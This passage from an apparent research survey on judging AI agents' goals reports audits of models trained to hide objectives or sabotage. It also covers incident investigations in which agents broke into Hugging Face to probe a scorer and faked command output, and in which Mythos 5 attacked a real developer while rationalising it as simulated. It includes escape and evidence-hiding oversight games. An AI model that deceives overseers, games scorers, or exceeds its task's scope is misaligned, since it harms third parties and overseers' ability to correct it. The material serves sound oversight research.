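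The researchers compared these debates with a form of consultancy without a critic. They scored the judges using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also measured how often judges did their own checking when they reached a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
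|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the last two, the critics were about as good as the judges, and the judges tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of testing it. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points but was still significant.

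Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic needs both a real advantage and a judge who will verify its claims, though they call this pattern a hypothesis. Both conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the study can't show whether one would be enough.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rounds left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the three successful pairings. This fits poorly with the original idea of debate, in which each reply narrows the disagreement. Programs and puzzle grids may be small enough for a judge to check an objection immediately, and longer exchanges may matter only for bigger tasks.

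The study had no human judges, so it doesn't show how often people would check a critic's claims. A non-expert may want to check a claim but not know how. A judge can easily test an objection that a certain input makes a program crash, but not an objection that two medicines interact badly, unless the critic can keep explaining until it reaches something the judge can look up.

### Debating what an agent is pursuing

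These experiments all measured whether judges answered factual questions correctly. None asked judges to decide what an agent's goal was, and a debate about that would need the kind of evidence that factual debates usually start with.

Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. A debate about whether the delivery robot's goal is to deliver or to recharge has the same problem when the charging point is beside the desk. The debaters can narrow their disagreement to a single move, but that move fits both goals, so the judge can't use it to tell which debater is right. Footage of the robot after someone has moved the charging point would show which goal it was pursuing, as long as the debaters can't fake the footage.

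The judge would also need a definition of the goal that can settle the last step. "The robot will go to the desk even if the charging point is in the opposite corner" is easier to judge than "The robot's goal is to deliver parcels", because a person can't look up a robot's goal but can move the charging point and watch. A critic could help most here, by suggesting an objective that the overseer had never considered and proposing a situation that would expose it. In a goal-identification test, people can only choose from a fixed list.

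Often no single situation shows which goal an agent has, and the evidence consists of many moves that each slightly favour one goal. The corridor calculations measured that evidence in nats, which can be added, so two systems could debate the total in the same way as the number of out-of-date bottles. The debate would narrow to one move, and the judge would have to say how much more likely that move was under one goal than under the other. Few people could do this precisely enough. If a dishonest debater overstated the evidence in each of 1,000 moves by 0.01 nats, making each likelihood ratio about 1% too high, no single check would look wrong. The total would be out by 10 nats, enough to turn even odds into odds of about 22,000 to 1.

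Debaters who have read a text know more about it than a judge who hasn't, but a debater arguing about an agent's goal may have seen only the same behaviour as the judge. Access to the agent's training data or internal activity could give the debater an advantage, but the judge would need a way to verify what it reported. Using a copy of the agent as a debater doesn't guarantee better information, because a system may be unable to describe its own objective accurately. Training is also supposed to make each debater expose the other's lies in order to win, but two copies of an agent with a hidden goal might both serve that goal better by keeping it hidden. To rely on their debate, the overseer would already have to know that they would put winning ahead of that goal.

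Overseers could avoid some of these problems by asking about a plan's consequences instead of the goal behind it. If a model recommends a plan because of its expected effects, Barnes and Christiano want it to tell people what those effects are. An overseer could then reject a harmful plan without identifying its goal. But even if a debate about the robot's next run correctly established that the parcel will reach the desk, the overseer would still not know what the robot would do if someone later moved the charging point, unless one of the debaters raised it.

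## Finding out what a language model was after: audits and incident investigations

Some investigators try to identify a language model's objective instead of checking its answers. In an audit, researchers train an objective or a habit into a model and test whether somebody else can find it. In an incident investigation, the model has already done something nobody asked for, and investigators have no known objective to check their conclusions against.

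Incidents can involve all four difficulties at once. In two incidents in July 2026, the agents could try almost anything on a computer network, and some worked for days. Runs with similar starts had different outcomes, and following them required expertise in computer security. The investigators also had no list of possible goals to choose from, unlike participants in a goal-identification test.

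### A model trained to keep a secret

Marks and colleagues proposed the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which one team trains a model to have a flaw and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Four human teams investigated the first model. According to *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism*, its developers had trained it to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. A reward model scores answers by imitating human judgements, and it is biased if it gives higher scores for something that doesn't make an answer better.

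The training had three stages, which Anthropic later repeated with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. In the first, the model learned from invented documents describing 52 of these biases. The finished copy did not reveal its objective when automated tests tried to draw it out. It also pursued high scores in tests unlike its training, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just 52 separate habits.

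One odd habit isn't enough for an auditor to identify a model's objective. Suppose a model recommends bottled water too often. That could be a quirk of its training data, an attempt to help an advertiser or a way to get higher marks from a scoring system. To tell which, the auditor has to find other odd habits and work out what they have in common.

Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes the same problem in a game where one team looked for models that were deliberately underperforming. Several techniques looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after learning which models those were.

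### Automated auditors

AI agents can play the same game many times, because each run starts with no memory of the last. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent investigated the model from the original game. The agent could talk to the model, search the model's training data and examine its internal activity. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it settled on an early idea.

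When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If runs were independent, four would have a 43% chance of including at least one success. With more runs than that, part of the difficulty is recognising the right answer among the wrong ones. The agents relied heavily on the training data and the model's internal activity, which most outside auditors can't see. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

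Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a wider range of models in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, they combined two methods of instilling it with two methods of stopping the model confessing to it. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

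With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Adding instead a tool that altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%. An unhelpful tool could hurt the agent's performance because the agent had a limited amount of text to work with and sometimes couldn't separate useful evidence from noise.

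The results also depended on how the model had learned the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all if those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which of these a model with a naturally acquired objective would resemble, so the percentages don't show how often an audit would find such an objective.

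Several of the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* are habits rather than objectives. An auditor can correctly report that a model flatters people without knowing whether it is pursuing approval, higher scores or something else. *AuditBench* therefore measures knowledge of what a model does as well as what it is pursuing.

### Sabotage that the summary missed

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's audits would catch a model working against the company. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to examine the results.

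The auditor classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. This is encouraging, but coin tosses would label all five correctly one time in 32, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage.

The automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs in its overall report. It had almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost these findings when it combined thousands of notes. If 1% of 2,100 conversations contain sabotage, there are 21 clear examples to find, but the average score barely changes. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

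In one of those conversations, a supposed Anthropic employee pressed a saboteur to release another model without authorisation. The saboteur refused, and someone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as evidence of good intentions. But in its written reasoning, the saboteur referred to "my actual hidden goal" and considered whether refusing would give it more freedom to sabotage later.

### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

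In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their computer-security skills. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's initial account that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

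Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had records of about 1,300 runs, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent to one another. Many of the records were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. These analysed 100 of the agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour and labelled every reason they found for joining:

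| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the system they had to attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Agents had 3.7 reasons on average, so these counts don't show which one mattered most. The AI analysts also picked a main reason for each agent, choosing understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. These two reasons are hard to separate, because an agent may have wanted the records to see how other attempts had been scored. METR had no time to check these classifications in detail.

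The agents' situation supports the same conclusion. Before the attack, they had already found a way to work out the test's answers, and many were convinced that their own task could not be solved as intended. But they believed that a scorer would read their records and disqualify anyone who had obtained the answer improperly. An agent in that position would gain little from another copy of the answer but could gain a lot from information about the scorer.

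In fact, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. An investigator who knew only the real scoring rules would have struggled to explain why they kept going. Their behaviour makes sense only given their false belief, which METR could find in their reasoning and messages. An investigator who misunderstands what options an agent thinks it has can infer the wrong goal, like the observer in the corridor who didn't know about the lift.

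The agents' written reasoning is also evidence against an innocent misunderstanding. In samples of 10 to 30 records, agents often acknowledged that their actions were unintended, and the investigators found none that had decided the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

It is less clear how much the agents cared about one another. Some risked or ended their own runs to get information for the group, which we wouldn't expect from an agent interested only in its own score. But many of these agents already expected to be disqualified, so their sacrifices are not strong evidence of concern for the others. One agent described its own prospects as "maybe already near zero" before agreeing to make such a sacrifice.

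The records were not completely reliable, because in at least 96 of them agents had faked the output of some of their commands. The cases METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The investigators also couldn't run the main model again or ask it questions, so their account relies on what the agents did and wrote at the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did much of the analysis, had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

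### Reruns and direct questions

When investigators can run a model again, they can test the explanation it gave. Suppose the delivery robot drives through an occupied meeting room and writes in its reasoning that the room is empty. Investigators can put the robot back at the door, add a note to its memory that a meeting is under way, and see what it does. They can also give a second copy of the robot the same note and ask whether driving through would disturb anyone.

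| Possible explanation | With the note, the robot | When asked, it says people would be |
|---|---|---|
| It had thought the room was empty | goes round | disturbed |
| It doesn't believe the note | drives through | undisturbed |
| It puts the short cut ahead of the people | drives through | disturbed |
| It doesn't consider the people while it is driving | drives through | disturbed |

If the robot drives through and says that people would be disturbed, an honest mistake about the room no longer explains its behaviour. The last two explanations predict the same results, but the robot's reasoning on the second run may help to tell them apart by showing whether it considered the people at all.

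### Mythos 5 and its "simulated" targets

The UK AI Security Institute used all three kinds of evidence after another incident in July 2026. During a computer-security test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software developer unconnected to the test, while stating that its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined whether that mistaken belief explained the attack.

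When the record of a long run no longer fits in a model's memory, the model continues from a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before an important step and replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for real people. They also added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the developer was real, had no connection to the test and was not an authorised target. They had the model continue the task from each version in a simulated environment, and separately asked it questions. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 for each model.

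With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. The explicit order therefore had a large effect on its behaviour, whereas information about harm and scope had almost none. With only 25 runs, the result is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 31% after the order.

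Mythos 5's reasons for calling the developer simulated were often poor. The most common was that the developer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Real developers use such files too, so the file is almost no evidence either way. Another reason was that the test had to be solvable, so the developer must be part of it. That assumes the attack was the intended solution, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

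All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have favoured the conclusion that the developer was real. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the developer simulated as the attack went on, although sound reasoning would usually have made it less likely to do so. When another model assessed only the results of Mythos 5's actions, it judged them to be evidence against a connection with the test in 18 of 25 runs and evidence for one in a single run.

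The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model favored conclusions that allowed it to continue. They think it was probably motivated to complete its assigned task, but acknowledge that this is hard to establish. Anthropic assessed similar incidents of its own and also found that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of biased reasoning, but could not identify a single cause in the model's training.

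Other models had the same inconsistency to a lesser degree. Six of the seven that the researchers compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that real people would be harmed. But when the researchers asked instead whether the developer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Because the result depended on the wording of the question, a model's answer to one question is not a reliable measure of what it believes.

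Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 took the attack to its final stage in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. When explaining why it stopped, Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles. If those stated reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 might well attack when the obstacles are smaller.

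Another reason Opus 5.5's score is hard to interpret is that Anthropic's newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the scenario was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have improved, or they may have behaved well because they thought they were being tested.

### What to conclude when the evidence disagrees

In the Mythos 5 investigation, the reruns are the best guide to what the model would do next. They show that telling it the truth about the developer was not enough to stop the attack. Its stated belief that the developer was simulated may still have played a part, because the model could read the clarifications and argue itself back into that belief. But if it did so because the belief let it continue, the belief was partly a result of its objective and can't fully explain the attack.

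Mythos 5's answers to direct questions show that it could recognise the harm from the information it had, but not that it did so while working on the task. Across the models tested, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training to avoid harm may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Researchers could test this by asking about harm during a run and then letting it continue. If the attacks stopped, the model had probably been failing to consider the harm, and if they continued, that explanation would be less plausible.

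Even reruns can't narrow the possible objectives to one, for the same reason that behaviour can't identify a single reward function. The objective "complete the task" fits most of what Mythos 5 did, but "complete the task unless someone forbids this method" fits better, because the explicit order stopped most of the attacks. Both objectives would lead to the same behaviour wherever nobody had forbidden the method.

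A model's written reasoning is stronger evidence when it incriminates the model than when it excuses it. A harmless model would rarely write that it had a hidden goal of sabotage, so the saboteur's reasoning about its refusal is strong evidence. But a model would write that its targets were simulated whether it believed this or was looking for a reason to continue. The Hugging Face agents' admissions that they were outside their task are therefore stronger evidence than Mythos 5's assurances.

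Anthropic found that one of its automated monitors that read a model's reasoning would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident, because the reasoning made the actions look acceptable. A monitor would have to check the claims in the reasoning against the evidence the model had seen. All these methods depend on reasoning that people can read, and the UK AI Security Institute warned in *Loss of oversight* (May 2026) that AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, since Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated.

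## Whether understanding fails gradually or at a threshold

Investigators of the July 2026 incidents worked out much of what the agents' objectives were. As tasks grow further, overseers' understanding might decline gradually, or it might hold up for a while and then collapse. A gradual decline gives overseers time to notice and get help, but a collapse may come without warning.

### What would count as a breaking point

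A study can find a threshold where none exists if it defines the threshold as the run length at which people identify an agent's goal no more often than by guessing. Suppose people choose among four goals and score 73% on runs of ten moves, and their lead over guessing halves whenever the run doubles in length. They score 49% on 20 moves, 37% on 40, 31% on 80 and 28% on 160, and never fall to the 25% expected from guessing. With 100 answers at each length, a score below about 33% can't be distinguished from guessing, so the study would put the threshold at 80 moves. With 400 answers it would be 160 moves, and with 10,000 it would be 640.

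Overseers can also score above chance without knowing which of their judgements to trust. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short programs with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's program contained an error that the supplied checks didn't reveal. People missed 43 of 71 such errors, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.12 when they missed the error and 4.30 when they caught it. This experiment tested whether people could judge a program, while the Ms. Pacman study tested whether they knew the agent's goals. In that study, Towers and colleagues found that accuracy fell as confidence rose when people read only the agent's next move.

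Another sign of trouble is an oversight aid that doesn't make people more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

AI assistance can also stop helping because people have become better at the task themselves. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked factual claims written by an AI model. As they improved with practice, even the best form of assistance stopped helping, and forms that pushed them towards an answer did harm. So when assistance stops helping, this suggests a threshold only if people's unaided accuracy is also falling.

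*Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight often collapses when a person's understanding falls below a threshold, defined as the minimum needed to oversee the system. In routine work, the AI makes up for whatever the person doesn't understand. The gap shows only when something goes wrong and the person has to work out which assumption failed. The paper has no new data to test this argument.

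A gradual loss of understanding could produce this kind of collapse. Suppose tracing a failure requires understanding ten linked parts of a system. An engineer who has a 95% chance of understanding each part can trace the failure 60% of the time. At 90% per part the figure is 35%, and at 80% it is 11%. A 15-point drop in the chance of understanding each part therefore reduces the chance of tracing the failure by almost 50 points.

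### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. They treat it as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. Each player has an Elo score, a rating system borrowed from chess, and the Guard wins with probability

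p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's score − Guard's score) ÷ 400))

The formula has no point at which the Guard suddenly starts to lose. The Guard wins half its games against an equal opponent and 24% when it is 200 points behind. At 400 points behind, the exponent is 1, so the Guard wins 1 ÷ (1 + 10) = 9.1% of games, and at 800 it wins 1%.

These scores measure skill at one particular game. Engels and colleagues relate them to a model's general score, g, which they take from the Chatbot Arena website:

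- below g₁, the model is too weak to play properly, and its game score stays at a low plateau
- between g₁ and g₂, its game score rises by α points for each general point
- above g₂, it plays as well as anyone can, and its game score stays at a high plateau

If α is 0.5 for both players and the game favours neither side, a general gap of 400 points becomes a gap of 200 in the game, and the Guard wins 24% of the time instead of 9.1%. The researchers found all three phases in a simple counting game. They then ran four games that resemble oversight more closely:

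| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of general ability on game scores | Success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters didn't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As five villagers, vote out one secret enemy | Both improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both improved, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
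| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI escaping from its company | Guards improved, Houdinis mostly didn't | 9.4% |

A debate judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. Debate has the highest success rate and looks much the safest, but if a breaking point means accuracy at chance, debate has nearly reached it at this gap.

The success rates are for chains of overseers. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues calculated the number of steps that gives the best result for each game.

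Suppose α is 1, and a game favours the Guard so much that it is an even match for a Houdini 400 general points above it. Overseeing that Houdini directly succeeds 50% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them splits the oversight into two games, and the Guard in each is effectively 200 points ahead. The Guard wins each game with probability 76%, and both with probability 58%. But if the game favours neither side, adding the intermediate model lowers the chance of success from 9.1% to 5.8%, because each of the two steps succeeds only 24% of the time.

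Language models played every role, so the results don't show how well people would do. The 14 models had general scores from 1103 to 1377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points. The figures for a gap of 400 therefore extend the fitted lines beyond the data and assume that neither side reaches a plateau. The researchers fitted only straight lines and plateaus, so a collapse could have appeared only as a very steep line between two plateaus. Gradual change fits their data, but they couldn't test whether it continues at larger gaps.

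Most of these games measure whether the Guard judges something correctly or prevents an escape. Mafia comes closest to testing knowledge of objectives, because the villagers must work out which player is against them. But the villagers already know that player's objective, while real overseers may not know an AI agent's.

### Why the four causes are hard to separate

Engels and colleagues could vary ability while keeping the game the same. But in ordinary work, longer tasks also tend to be larger, less predictable and more specialised.

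Some of these links come from what makes a task long. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) points out that one script can complete many independent operations in a single turn. An agent needs many turns when it has to read each result before choosing its next action, largely because it can't predict the environment. Test design can also link the causes. *UltraHorizon* (2025) makes a task longer by adding hidden rules, so the agent also has more to discover. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) suggests using plan length as a rough measure of goal complexity. Researchers who did this couldn't tell whether plan length or goal complexity made the goal harder to understand.

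The expertise gap can also widen during the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, who found that using AI impaired developers' understanding of a programming library they were learning. People who delegate for longer may therefore become less able to judge the result.

An apparent effect of length could come entirely from expertise. Suppose people identify an agent's goal 80% of the time in a familiar subject and 40% of the time in a specialist one, whatever the length of the run. A researcher collects 100 short runs and 100 long ones from real work:

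| | Familiar subject | Specialist subject | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short runs | 90 runs, 80% correct | 10 runs, 40% correct | 76% |
| Long runs | 20 runs, 80% correct | 80 runs, 40% correct | 48% |

Accuracy seems to fall by 28 points as runs get longer, although length has no effect, because most of the long runs are in specialist subjects, where people are less accurate. Even if long runs raised people's accuracy to 85% in familiar subjects and 45% in specialist ones, overall accuracy on long runs would be only 53%, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that length reduced accuracy.

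Understanding can also decline with task length simply because there are more stages to follow, even if no stage is harder than the others. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that completes each of four separate repairs 80% of the time. It should complete all four 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time, even if the later repairs are no harder. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something else about the long task is lowering its success rate. Researchers could make the same comparison for overseers by testing how often people follow each stage of a run on its own, multiplying the results, and comparing the product with how often people follow the whole run.

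### An experiment that would separate them

A factorial experiment tests every combination of its factors, so each factor varies independently of the others. Such an experiment on the four causes could use a robot that collects medicines for a series of patients. The medicines and illnesses would be invented so that nobody knew them beforehand.

| Cause | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
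| Size | 25 squares, one kind of obstacle | 2,500 squares, many kinds of obstacle |
| Length | 20 moves | 200 moves |
| Chance | Dry floor | Floor that reverses one move in three |
| Expertise gap | Overseer has studied the medicines for an hour | Overseer has not |

This gives 16 combinations. The researchers would choose at random who studied the medicines, because real pharmacists and office workers differ in other ways. They would train four robots, whose goals are to cure patients, save money, use up old stock and finish quickly. Someone who hasn't studied the medicines could check a bottle's price and date but not whether the medicine suits the patient.

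Every run would have the same list of goals, display, distance to the first bottle and share of moves that distinguish between goals. Reviewing time should increase in proportion to the number of moves, so that people have as long to think about each move in longer runs as in shorter ones. A separate group could have a fixed total time, as busy overseers usually do.

After each run, participants would say how probable they thought each goal was, which would show whether their confidence still tracked their accuracy. They would also judge whether the robot had brought the right bottles, which would show whether the same conditions harm both kinds of understanding.

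An ideal observer would provide the baseline, because some runs contain less evidence than others. The researchers could then score people by

share of available accuracy = (people's accuracy − chance) ÷ (ideal observer's accuracy − chance)

Suppose people identify the goal correctly 76% of the time on a dry floor and 50% on a slippery one, while the ideal observer is right 98% and 61% of the time. With four possible goals, chance is 25%, so people achieve 70% of the ideal observer's above-chance accuracy on the dry floor and 69% on the slippery one. Their scores fall by 26 points almost entirely because the runs on the slippery floor contain less evidence. Distinguishing missing knowledge from poor reasoning would require running the ideal observer both with and without knowledge of the medicines.

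*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) compared people's step-by-step guesses about an agent's goal with a Bayesian model's, both when the agent planned well and when it made mistakes. People could recognise the goal even when the agent had used up the keys it needed to reach it.

The experiment should also show whether the causes make each other worse. Longer runs may help trained people, who can use the extra evidence, but not untrained people. Longer runs should compensate for a slippery floor, but only if people can keep track of them. If size and chance each lowered scores by 5 points alone but by 40 together, a team that had tested them separately would greatly underestimate their combined effect.

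With 1,600 independent answers spread evenly over the 16 combinations, the researchers could estimate the average effect of each cause to within about 5 points, but how much one cause changes the effect of another only to within about 10. With only two settings per cause, they also couldn't tell whether a decline is gradual or sudden. Testing five lengths instead of two would give 40 combinations and a much clearer picture of how the decline happens.

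### What existing studies cover

Existing studies cover only a few of the 16 combinations, and many of them measure something other than knowledge of goals:

| High settings | Closest evidence | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baker and colleagues' mazes | Infer a goal |
| Size | Towers and colleagues' Ms. Pacman study | Identify a goal |
| Chance | Hilpert and colleagues' learning robots | Describe goals, with no marking |
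| Expertise gap | Recchia and colleagues' chat experiment | Judge answers |
| Length and expertise gap | Suh and colleagues' Atlas study | Rate their own understanding |
| All four | METR's Hugging Face investigation | Infer goals, with no known answer |

These studies also used different agents, participants and questions, so comparing their results can't replace a factorial experiment. Deployed systems provide little evidence about long runs either. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

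*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* has the closest plan for a broader experiment. It proposed testing explanations in a grid world, a lunar-landing game and a navigation task, then repeating the navigation task while participants also watched another robot. The grid world and the lunar-landing game differ in several kinds of complexity. Only the two versions of the navigation task would isolate a single difference, the overseer's workload. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* later crossed the number of reward features with the type of explanation, combining one cause of declining understanding with a possible remedy.

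In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners caught 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Success on individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, too few to show whether skill matters more on harder tasks.

Studies without human participants have varied two causes more cleanly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave language models the knowledge and plans they needed, then separately varied the number of turns and the amount of work per turn. *Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents* tested how well algorithms infer goals when observations are missing or wrong and when less is known about the agent's reasoning. No experiment seems to have varied two of the four causes independently and asked people to identify an agent's goal.

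### The case for a gradual decline

Those who expect a gradual decline can point to Engels and colleagues' fitted lines, and to tools that make up for some human weaknesses. In Jain and colleagues' study, an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and the average person 75.1%. But people did better than the AI on the 280 of 1,918 claims about which it was least confident. Sending those claims to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving the people search results without the AI's opinion raised it to 91.3%. Such a system could send people fewer claims as the AI improved, as long as the AI's confidence still predicted its mistakes well.

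An agent could also ask for help. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, simulated an agent crossing a grid with lava in it. At each step the agent could act or ask, and a simulated person could trust it or step in. The person didn't know the agent's goal and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. The two still learned to avoid the lava and finish the task. But the person could step in only when the agent asked, so the method depends on the agent having a reason to ask. The method made the agent safer but didn't improve anyone's understanding of its goal.

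### The case for a sudden loss

The case for a sudden loss of understanding is strongest when the agent can influence what its overseer believes. Suppose the delivery robot is heading west to the charging point, and in a typical run of 100 moves it goes west 80 times and east 20 times. The overseer sees only a list of the moves, and the robot can secretly delete some of the westward ones.

Deleting 70% of the robot's 80 moves west leaves 24 on the list, along with 20 moves east. By the earlier corridor calculation, an ideal observer who doesn't know about the deletions will be 99.6% sure that the robot is heading for the charging point, which is correct. Deleting 80% leaves only 16 moves west, and the same observer will be 99.6% sure that the robot is heading for the desk. In a run of ten moves instead of 100, raising the deletions from 70% to 80% would lower the observer's confidence in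 the charging point only from about 64% to 36%. The switch is sharper in a longer record because the observer has more misleading evidence to add up.

Training can have a similar threshold. In Lang and colleagues' software-installation example, a small drop in the evaluator's suspicion can lead the agent to learn to hide its errors instead of showing them.

An overseer who can't imagine being deceived may not notice deception. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* simulates observers who differ in how deeply they can reason about another agent's thinking. An observer too simple to model a deceiver mistook the deceiver's behaviour for randomness, while an observer one level above the deceiver recognised the intention to deceive. When the researchers made all behaviour noisier, the simple observer made the same mistake with less certainty. In these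 simulations, detection depends on whether the observer can represent the deception at all, so a small difference in sophistication can have a large effect.

Engels and colleagues found little sign of this among their models. Stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no better at escaping detection. However, the researchers only prompted these models to deceive, and the strongest was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. Wen and colleagues trained models to win approval, but they compared people's judgements only before and after training, which can't show whether any change was gradual.

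If overseers are simply running out of usable evidence, their accuracy should level off at chance, but if an agent is shaping their beliefs, their accuracy could fall well below chance while their confidence stays high. Researchers could test which is happening by letting the robot delete 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the moves that reveal its goal, and asking people at each level which goal it had and how sure they were.
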